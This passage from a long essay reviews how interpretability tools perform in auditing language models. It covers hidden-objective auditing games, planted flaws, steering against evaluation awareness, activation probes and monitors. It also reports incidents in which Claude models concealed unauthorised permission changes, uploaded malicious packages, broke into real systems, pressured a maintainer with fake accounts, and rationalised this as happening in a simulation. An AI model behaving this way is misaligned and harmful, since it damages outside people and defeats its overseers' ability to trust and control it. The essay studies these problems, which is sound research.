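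*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay on a personal blog, argues that pragmatic interpretability often yields neither better results than simpler methods nor much understanding. Working with a model's internals is harder than using those methods, and it often performs worse. Researchers also abandon any line of research that doesn't improve the metric, so they don't learn much about the model. The essay gives the example of methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The description may include thoughts that the activations don't contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activations produced it. The essay urges researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

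This warning is fair to anyone who insists on using interpretability tools for a task that doesn't need them, but it applies less well to DeepMind's advice to use whatever works. The shutdown study had none of the extra drawbacks, and it both changed the model's behaviour and explained something about it. The warning applies better to the evaluation-awareness vector, which worked although the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. That gap matters if they needed an explanation, but not if they only needed to keep the model from recognising the test.

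### Judging research by the decisions it enables

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar standard for the whole field, judging research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. The paper calls research actionable only if people would not have made those decisions without it. For instance, a developer might remove harmful training examples, or a doctor might decide when to overrule a diagnosis.

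Orgad and colleagues rate research on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers say what somebody should do. "This could inform safety research" rates low, and exact instructions rate high. *Validation* is how well the researchers have shown that doing it helps. The original study of the John and Mary circuit rates low on both, though Orgad and colleagues consider such exploratory work essential. They want researchers to stop comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and to include prompting and further training as baselines.

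The field still falls short of this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable. The proposal is broader than DeepMind's because it counts improvements to a model's performance as well as its safety, and it includes decisions made long after the research. For example, induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The example also supports Ngo's case, because researchers found those heads in tiny models while trying to understand how transformers work. In 2021, they might not have been able to give a convincing account of what decision the work would change.

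The definition is hard to apply strictly because it requires knowing what people would have done without the research. It also tests usefulness better than truth. Orgad and colleagues give some of their highest ratings to ROME and similar editing methods, which were inspired by the idea that MLP layers store facts. Someone can make a concrete, well-tested decision to use ROME even though its successful edits are poor evidence for that idea.

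## Finding goals planted in a model

A decision can turn out well even when the explanation behind it is wrong, so researchers also test their methods on models with planted flaws. In an *auditing game*, organisers train a model to have a flaw, and investigators who know nothing about the training report what they think is wrong with the model. The organisers then compare the report with the flaw they planted.

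This test addresses the fear that methods look good without working better than judging explanations by their plausibility does, because a convincing but wrong answer still fails. The investigators also can't pick out their best examples afterwards, because they have to commit to an answer before they learn the truth. But the test scores only the final answer, so a team that finds the planted goal by reading the training data has shown little about its interpretability tools, even if it used them too.

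### A model trained to please its grader

Sam Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers roughly as a human rater would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this.

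*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a later audit of a version of the model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and describes how it was trained. The training began with invented documents about a fictional research paper attributed to a group at Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor might therefore notice chocolate in an omelette recipe without learning why it was there, but had to find the goal behind such habits to win.

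*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. SAEs were one of several techniques used in the game. Marks and colleagues also introduced a black-box method that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

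It is hard to say how much the SAEs contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in this game depended crucially on access to the training data. Anyone who can search that data for "reward model" will find the Oxford documents, and a real flaw is unlikely to come with documents that describe it. There were also only four teams, and three wins out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

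### Agents that can play more than once

People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. A single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

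Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fake Oxford documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text that excluded them. The successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

In their own audit, they therefore trained an SAE on generic text only. They compared it with a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), made of two language models. One turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the other produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so the text must carry information about the activation, but this objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the pair on ordinary summaries and then penalising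 large changes.

Agents with only an NLA and ordinary conversation sometimes found the hidden goal. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA texts that described this as a known reward-model bias. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that agents with NLA access succeeded in 12% of runs. The SAE didn't reliably help in any set-up. It showed the agents individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. When the agents could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents, they often found these almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

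Twelve per cent is a low success rate, and some of the successes may have come from information already in the NLA's weights. Both halves of the NLA started as copies of the audited model, so their weights had absorbed the Oxford documents before they received any activations. This wouldn't matter to an auditor if the answer is right, but it weakens the evidence that the NLA read the idea from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that NLA texts contain false statements about the input, though these usually get the general theme right. They trust a claim more when it recurs at several token positions.

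### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The tool that works best on one model may do poorly on another. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that showed it and by training on invented documents that described it. The models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. Combining these methods gave four versions for each behaviour.

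The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups, and ended every investigation with ten guesses. A language model then judged whether any of the ten was right, which makes the scoring generous. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
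|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and prefilling makes it start its reply with particular words. These tricks helped the agent when another language model wrote a variety of prompts for it and returned all the answers, but not when the agent had to use them by itself.

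The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from chats and received the same weaker training. On models that received the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the easiest models, though it had an advantage there because continuing a document resembles their training.

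White-box tools had some successes that the averages don't show. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded 14 times with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and 15 times with each of two of the black-box tools.

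### Why good clues don't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues often found that a tool did well when they scored its output directly but didn't help the agent that used it. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the agent never used the tool at all, as happened in two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue. The model had a habit of hardcoding the answers to tests it couldn't pass honestly, and an SAE pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the habit.

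A better investigator might have made better use of these clues. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study came out, and the researchers expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about what helps a particular agent than about how much information the white-box tools extract. It still matters for the fear that methods fail on real problems, because somebody has to turn that information into a correct diagnosis.

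The organisers' answers need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than ordinary Llama did, but that is a weaker test. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who misses it may be accurately reporting what the model does.

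Other suites test different kinds of concealment. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares black-box and white-box methods on models that keep a secret, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses ten models to study deliberate underperformance. The sandbagging study had only one team of auditors, so it couldn't estimate a detection rate.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

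Planted flaws may be much easier to find than real ones. A company trains a chatbot on a huge variety of text, while the maker of a model organism often takes a finished model and trains it further on thousands of examples about one thing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that this further training leaves traces in the model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

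They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 pieces of web text and compared activations in a middle layer. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

*δ* = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

They then translated *δ* into the words it made the model most likely to produce. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "Culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with baking. They also added a multiple of *δ* to the activations as a steering vector, which made the model produce text much like its fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cake model started writing about cakes.

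The team tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An agent based on GPT-5 saw the translated words and the steered text, and could send five prompts to the models. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about activations did so for 39%. Many of these successes were partial, since naming the subject "cake baking" was enough even if the agent identified none of the false facts. By a stricter standard, the rates were 30% and 1%.

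Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along *δ* with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the models had overfit. The broader training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no such traces.

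These results make success on a planted flaw much less impressive, especially for a tool that compares the model with the version from before the flaw was planted. The tool may be detecting that someone trained the model on one narrow subject, and a model that developed a flaw during normal training may not have had such narrow training.

Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs had all helped in earlier audits of planted flaws. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether they also help with behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". An agent read each transcript and predicted whether such an edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions.

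Karvonen and colleagues suggest why. In a model with a planted secret, an auditor can look for ideas in the activations that don't appear in the prompt. If the activations represent gold and the prompt never mentions it, that is a good clue. In the Gemma case, the cause was in the prompt, and the auditor had to learn that the parameter names produced the mistake. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour, but the NLA texts explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This shows that success on planted flaws may not carry over even to simpler questions about ordinary behaviour. It isn't quite a test of finding hidden goals, though, since the auditor could already see the cause and might have guessed its effect without help.

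### Making planted flaws harder to see

Minder and colleagues propose mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, so that a constant bias toward cakes no longer helps the model fit the data. Adding even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer identified the subject reliably. However, some models also learned the false facts less well.

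Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found this remedy less dependable. They planted three harmless habits in small models with about a billion weights: believing the false cake facts, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often, because a tool might otherwise do better on one version just because the habit was stronger. In eight comparisons, mixing related and unrelated data in equal amounts made the habit harder for an activation oracle to find in two cases, easier in two, and about equally hard in four.

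Two other methods worked better. One builds the habit into the model's normal training instead of adding it at the end. The other is *distillation*, which trains a fresh model on the answers of a model that already has the habit. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the models distilled from them, possibly because a distilled model learns the habit only through its effect on another model's ordinary answers. Distillation also takes much less work than repeating a large part of a model's training.

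The ranking of the training methods changed with the habit, the model and the tool, so Szablewski and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from any single model organism. Their own models are too small for sophisticated deception, and a planted habit such as preferring Italian food is very different from plotting against a developer. They generally got the best results by comparing a model with its original, but an auditor of a frontier model may have no suitable original.

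Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that make interpretability methods look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had made their conversation worse and their written reasoning unnatural. Retraining with a gentler method removed most of this damage. The logit lens, which reads likely words from activations, improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

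Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend moving the finished model part of the way back towards the original:

new weight = (1 − *q*) × original weight + *q* × trained weight.

If training moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.5, a *q* of 0.7 would set it to 1.35. Lower values of *q* preserve more of the model's normal abilities but weaken the planted behaviour, so the maker has to find a value that keeps enough of both.

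### When an audit finds nothing

In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability was unlikely to show reliably that a model isn't deceptive, though he had once believed it could. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, he argued, because their tools capture only part of what a model does. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned, and he thought black-box methods had equally serious problems.

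How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on how often the audit would have found a flaw if there was one. Call this detection rate *d*, and let *f* be the rate of false alarms on models without the flaw. After an audit that finds nothing,

new odds of a flaw = old odds × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that the audit never raises a false alarm:

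| Detection rate | Where such a rate comes from | Chance of a hidden goal after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | One agent playing the hidden-objective game | 18% |
| 22% | Average of all tools on the hardest AuditBench models | 16% |
| 58% | Best tool across AuditBench | 9.5% |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 2.4% |
| 99% | Hypothetical | 0.25% |

A clean result from the best tool in AuditBench would only about halve the estimated chance that a model has a hidden goal. To lower that chance from 20% to 0.1%, the audit would need to catch about 99.6% of hidden goals. False alarms make a clean result less informative, because fewer models without hidden goals get one. With a detection rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, a clean result would lower the chance from 20% to only about 12%.

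Finding something can be much more informative. With a detection rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a positive result would raise the chance from 20% to 74%. The auditors could then check the finding directly, for example by trying to trigger the behaviour.

Few studies measure false alarms, since most auditing games use only models that have a flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. A human auditor and an automated agent used behavioural methods to examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two without that training. The human auditor classified all five correctly. This was a good result, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the sample was small. Detecting three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on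 two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

Repeating an audit helps less if the method tends to miss the same goals each time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit detects half of all such goals. One clean result would lower the chance to 11%, and a second would lower it to about 6% if the audits were independent. But if the method always finds the same half of possible goals, the second audit would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 11%. The AuditBench results look somewhat like this. With chat alone, the agent detected a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but its habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. A second audit is therefore more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence, which is one reason to keep white-box tools even where black-box tools do better on average.

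All of these detection rates come from planted flaws. If real flaws leave less evidence, or if a capable model hides them better, the true rates are lower and a clean audit is less reassuring than the table suggests. Nobody planted the flaws in a released model, so auditors have to guess the detection rate.

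## Interpretability in safety checks and incident investigations of released models

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update. Nobody had planted this flaw, and the public encountered it before any auditor did. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts treats the episode as a missed opportunity for his field. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations. Potts writes that if interpretability had played a meaningful role in this case, it would have convinced him that the field can help make AI safe, and that he still had no such success story.

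He also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would pay for large teams of people and AI systems to provoke bad behaviour, and would rely on them for the near future. He would invest in interpretability too, for when behavioural tests begin to fail. Within two months of his essay, Anthropic had a behavioural test whose results it couldn't take at face value.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

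Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in scenarios that tempt a model to do harm. It measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse with real users, so the score could mean that the model was safe or that the scenarios were unconvincing.

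Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic used a steering vector to reduce a model's suspicion that it was being tested, since a suspicious model can take an assurance that the scenario is real as part of the test. They built the vector from the difference between activations on test-like text and on ordinary text, and subtracted it during the scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Nanda presented this case first in his talk on pragmatic interpretability.

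A plain vector from one pair of prompts did this at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The model's remarks had already shown which concept to suppress, so the group didn't need an SAE to find it.

General damage to the model could also explain the rise, since strong enough steering in any direction can disrupt a model and make it misbehave. The audit included control vectors to test for this. If steering of the same strength along unrelated directions has less effect, general damage is an unlikely cause.

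Controls of this kind can't show that the vector represents only awareness of tests. Text that looks like a test differs from ordinary text in other ways, so the vector may also represent general suspicion or attention to ethics. Subtracting it could then make the model less careful as well as less aware of being tested. Steering along a direction for something like suspicion of strangers would be a better control for this than steering along a random direction. Steering may also put the activations in a state that the model never reaches by itself, as with the misleading patches in GPT-2.

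The 8% figure depends on how strongly the researchers steered the model, and the scenarios are rare in ordinary use, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users. The experiment does show that the 0% figure depended on something inside the model that could change, which was useful to know before release. This partly meets Potts's request, although the concern had first come from reading the transcripts.

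### Activations put into words

Investigators can use a steering vector to test a suspicion they already have. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short text and back, can also suggest new ones. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several cases from that audit.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA texts suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian, and "Russian" appeared in them before the model reached "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. This led them to examine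 the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's first language from faint clues.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to meeting Potts's test. The fault was real, the activations suggested a cause, and the researchers confirmed it in the training data, a check that did not depend on the NLA being right. But the problem was much smaller than GPT-4o's flattery, and nobody needed a white-box tool to notice it. A developer who saw English prompts getting Russian replies might have thought to search the training data for mismatched languages anyway, so the NLA may only have saved time by making that search an obvious next step.

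Claims about a model's motives are harder to confirm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model, describes a case in which the model inserted code to give itself a permission it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces and presented this as innocent tidying. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, researchers found strong internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment", and the output of a tool that puts activations into words described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

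The transcript already showed what the model did, and the activations added evidence about why. Two kinds of readout agreed, which strengthens that evidence, but both read the same activations. A model that has just written code to remove traces could represent concealment because the code is about concealment, whatever its reasons for writing it. To show that this representation influenced what the model did, someone would have to suppress it and see whether the model still removed the traces.

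Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried that kind of test on NLAs in a harmless setting. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a carrot, and the NLA text at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference between them as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. So the text had captured something the model used, but not precisely enough to control it reliably.

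NLA texts can also be wrong in their details, as in the audit of the model with a hidden objective. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king the passage doesn't mention, perhaps because the wrong king of the right dynasty is almost as useful for rebuilding the activation. Even good texts are incomplete, since the NLAs in the study recovered only 60–80% of the variance in activations.

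A reader can catch an invented king by checking the passage, but nobody can directly observe whether the model privately suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether claims of such suspicion appear where one would expect. NLA texts mentioned evaluation awareness more often on test transcripts than on real users' conversations, and less often after the researchers had rewritten a test to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool tracks something related to evaluation awareness on average, but weaker evidence about any one conversation, which is what an incident investigation usually has to explain.

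### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a practice network. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

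Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it said. White-box methods ought to be useful in such cases, because the investigators knew what the model had done and written but not whether it believed what it wrote.

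They used NLAs and a *template lens*, or T-lens. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes just before a given word in a large collection of text. If the activation resembles the one that usually precedes "perhaps", that is a sign of doubt, even when the model writes something confident. These were the main results for Mythos 5 and for an unreleased research model that had attacked outside systems in another of the incidents:

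| Signal | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: doubt in the T-lens while the reasoning described a simulation | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5: NLA text indicating that the environment was real | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5: NLA text describing rationalisation in answers to questions | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
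| Research model: the same in its answers | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

The 19% figure, which looks like the most striking of these, needs a comparison. If the same NLA also produced "this is real" on 19% of actions in an exercise that really was simulated, the figure would be uninformative. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one NLA text, the agent has confirmed that a "real" Stripe payment page loaded, which could mean that the page belonged to the real Stripe or merely that it loaded properly. Since the model was looking at the real internet, its activations probably carried some signs of that, whether or not those signs affected its conclusions.

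Anthropic raises a similar problem with the signs of rationalisation. When the model writes an argument that its situation is simulated and then carries on, an NLA text such as "building a justification for continuing" may describe only what the model wrote.

For the research model, Anthropic did look for the signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. It found none, but the signal was rare. In 225 answers to the main question, the model said it wouldn't proceed against real targets, but it continued anyway in 210 of them. If the comparison group was only the other 15, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signal in it even if the signal were equally common in both groups.

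Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own, but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Its researchers put the most trust in the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions, because they have the most experience interpreting them. This is a frank admission from a company with one of the largest interpretability teams. It is also a little uncomfortable, because trusting the written reasoning is what had gone wrong in July.

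### Checking the claim without activations

The better evidence about Mythos 5 came from testing its behaviour. The investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

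They also *resampled* the transcript, which means editing it, restarting the model from a chosen point and recording what it does next. When they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, the share of runs in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a completely unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

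Follow-up questions added to the doubts. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. This evidence required no access to the model's internals, and it supports Anthropic's main conclusion better than the NLA texts do. What the model wrote about the simulation can't have been the main cause of its actions, because the researchers could change one with little effect on the other.

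Activations suggested that the model also represented doubts it didn't write down. This may well be right, since it agrees with the answers to questions. But the resampling experiments tested whether beliefs the model *stated* affected its behaviour. They don't show that the signals in the T-lens and NLA texts were doubts, or that those signals had any effect. Steering against them, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, might have tested this more directly.

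White-box analysis found less in the research model. This model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. NLA texts consistently indicated rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its access was real and was looking for reasons to continue. Elsewhere in its reasoning, the tools found no sign that it was hiding doubts. This negative result is useful because it shows that the method doesn't find hidden doubts in every model. The behavioural evidence of bias was clearer. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence from the testing period to be signs of a real system, while the original had accepted only 31%.

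Claude Opus 4.7 needed no mind-reading at all. It had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and it said openly that the company was real. The investigators suspected that it simply assumed it had permission, and checked this by resampling:

| Edit to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
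| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A firm note from the user that access was prohibited | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but evidence that the target was real made almost none. Anthropic reports no white-box finding for this incident, and it is hard to see what one would have added. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system after trying to give up on its task. That incident has so far had only a limited assessment, based on the model's reasoning and answers.

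Anthropic's audit before release had not revealed misalignment this severe in any of these models, so any white-box checks it included missed it too. The main reason is probably that nobody had tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Reading activations doesn't help much with situations the auditors didn't think to test.

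### An investigation from outside

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July, this time with a deliberate internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

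AISI's researchers built simulated copies of the test and questioned Mythos 5 about what it was allowed to do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often claimed its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent results. By studying its behaviour, outside researchers had reached much the same view of Mythos 5's excuses as Anthropic had in September with its full set of tools. This agreement makes the view more credible, but also makes the contribution of the activations look smaller.

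White-box methods might help more with the open question of why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. Anthropic has some evidence for training. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting limits scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released version. But the behaviour being scored could itself depend on the model recognising a test.

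The obvious experiment is to repeat what Lindsey's group did with Sonnet 4.5 and suppress the newer models' awareness of being tested. The result would be harder to interpret than it was for Sonnet 4.5, which behaved worse when it was less aware of a test. In Anthropic's recreations of the capture-the-flag incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only in runs where they had said that the environment was simulated, so removing that belief might make them behave better. The beliefs "I am being tested" and "nobody real can get hurt" often occur together in such a scenario but have opposite effects on behavior, so researchers would have to separate them before they could learn anything from a single steering vector.

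### Probes in production

Although the explanations remain uncertain, the linear probe, the simplest white-box tool, is now in everyday use. Companies have to screen enormous numbers of conversations for misuse, and a probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. If a layer has 5,000 activations, scoring one token takes about 5,000 multiplications. A separate reviewing model with ten billion weights needs around ten billion, or about two million times as many.

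In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported on probes they built to detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was that probes that did well on familiar data failed when the inputs changed in ways that are normal in production, particularly from short texts to long ones. New probe designs helped with long texts, but handling a wider range of changes also required more varied training data. The work informed the probes Google then deployed in Gemini.

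The researchers got the best balance of cost and accuracy by pairing a probe with a language model that reviews difficult cases. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of a million conversations were harmful, and the probe caught 95 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would pass only about 10,100 conversations, or 1% of the traffic, to the reviewer. The reviewer could then throw out most of the false alarms, but if it read only what the probe flagged, it could not catch the five harmful conversations that the probe missed.

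OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which activation probes are "layer 0". Above them are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and finally people. The system is meant to catch misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by models inside the company. This purpose is much closer to the original hopes for interpretability than screening users' requests for misuse.

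Anthropic's incidents also tested probes on behaviour that nobody had planted. The company later ran the probe classifiers that protect its recent models on three of the incidents. Based on the models' actions alone, the probes flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript. In production, a single flag can be enough to end a session, so the probes would have stopped all three incidents.

That result is impressive for such a simple method, but it concerns hacking more than misalignment. Many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the public internet, when they were still following the exercise's instructions. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in its cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much legitimate activity. A probe like this can recognise an attack without having any information about whether the model had permission, which was the whole question with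 Opus 4.7.

A probe for misbehaviour itself would be more useful here. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and probes that detect it with little enough compute for large-scale use. Like Goodfire's work on neurons, the finding deserves an outside replication. The probes also can't establish that models "know" they are cheating, as the title says, because a probe can separate cheating from honest work if the two merely involve different kinds of activity, such as reading the file that contains the tests. That may not matter to someone who only wants an alarm, as long as it still works on a new kind of task.

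### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

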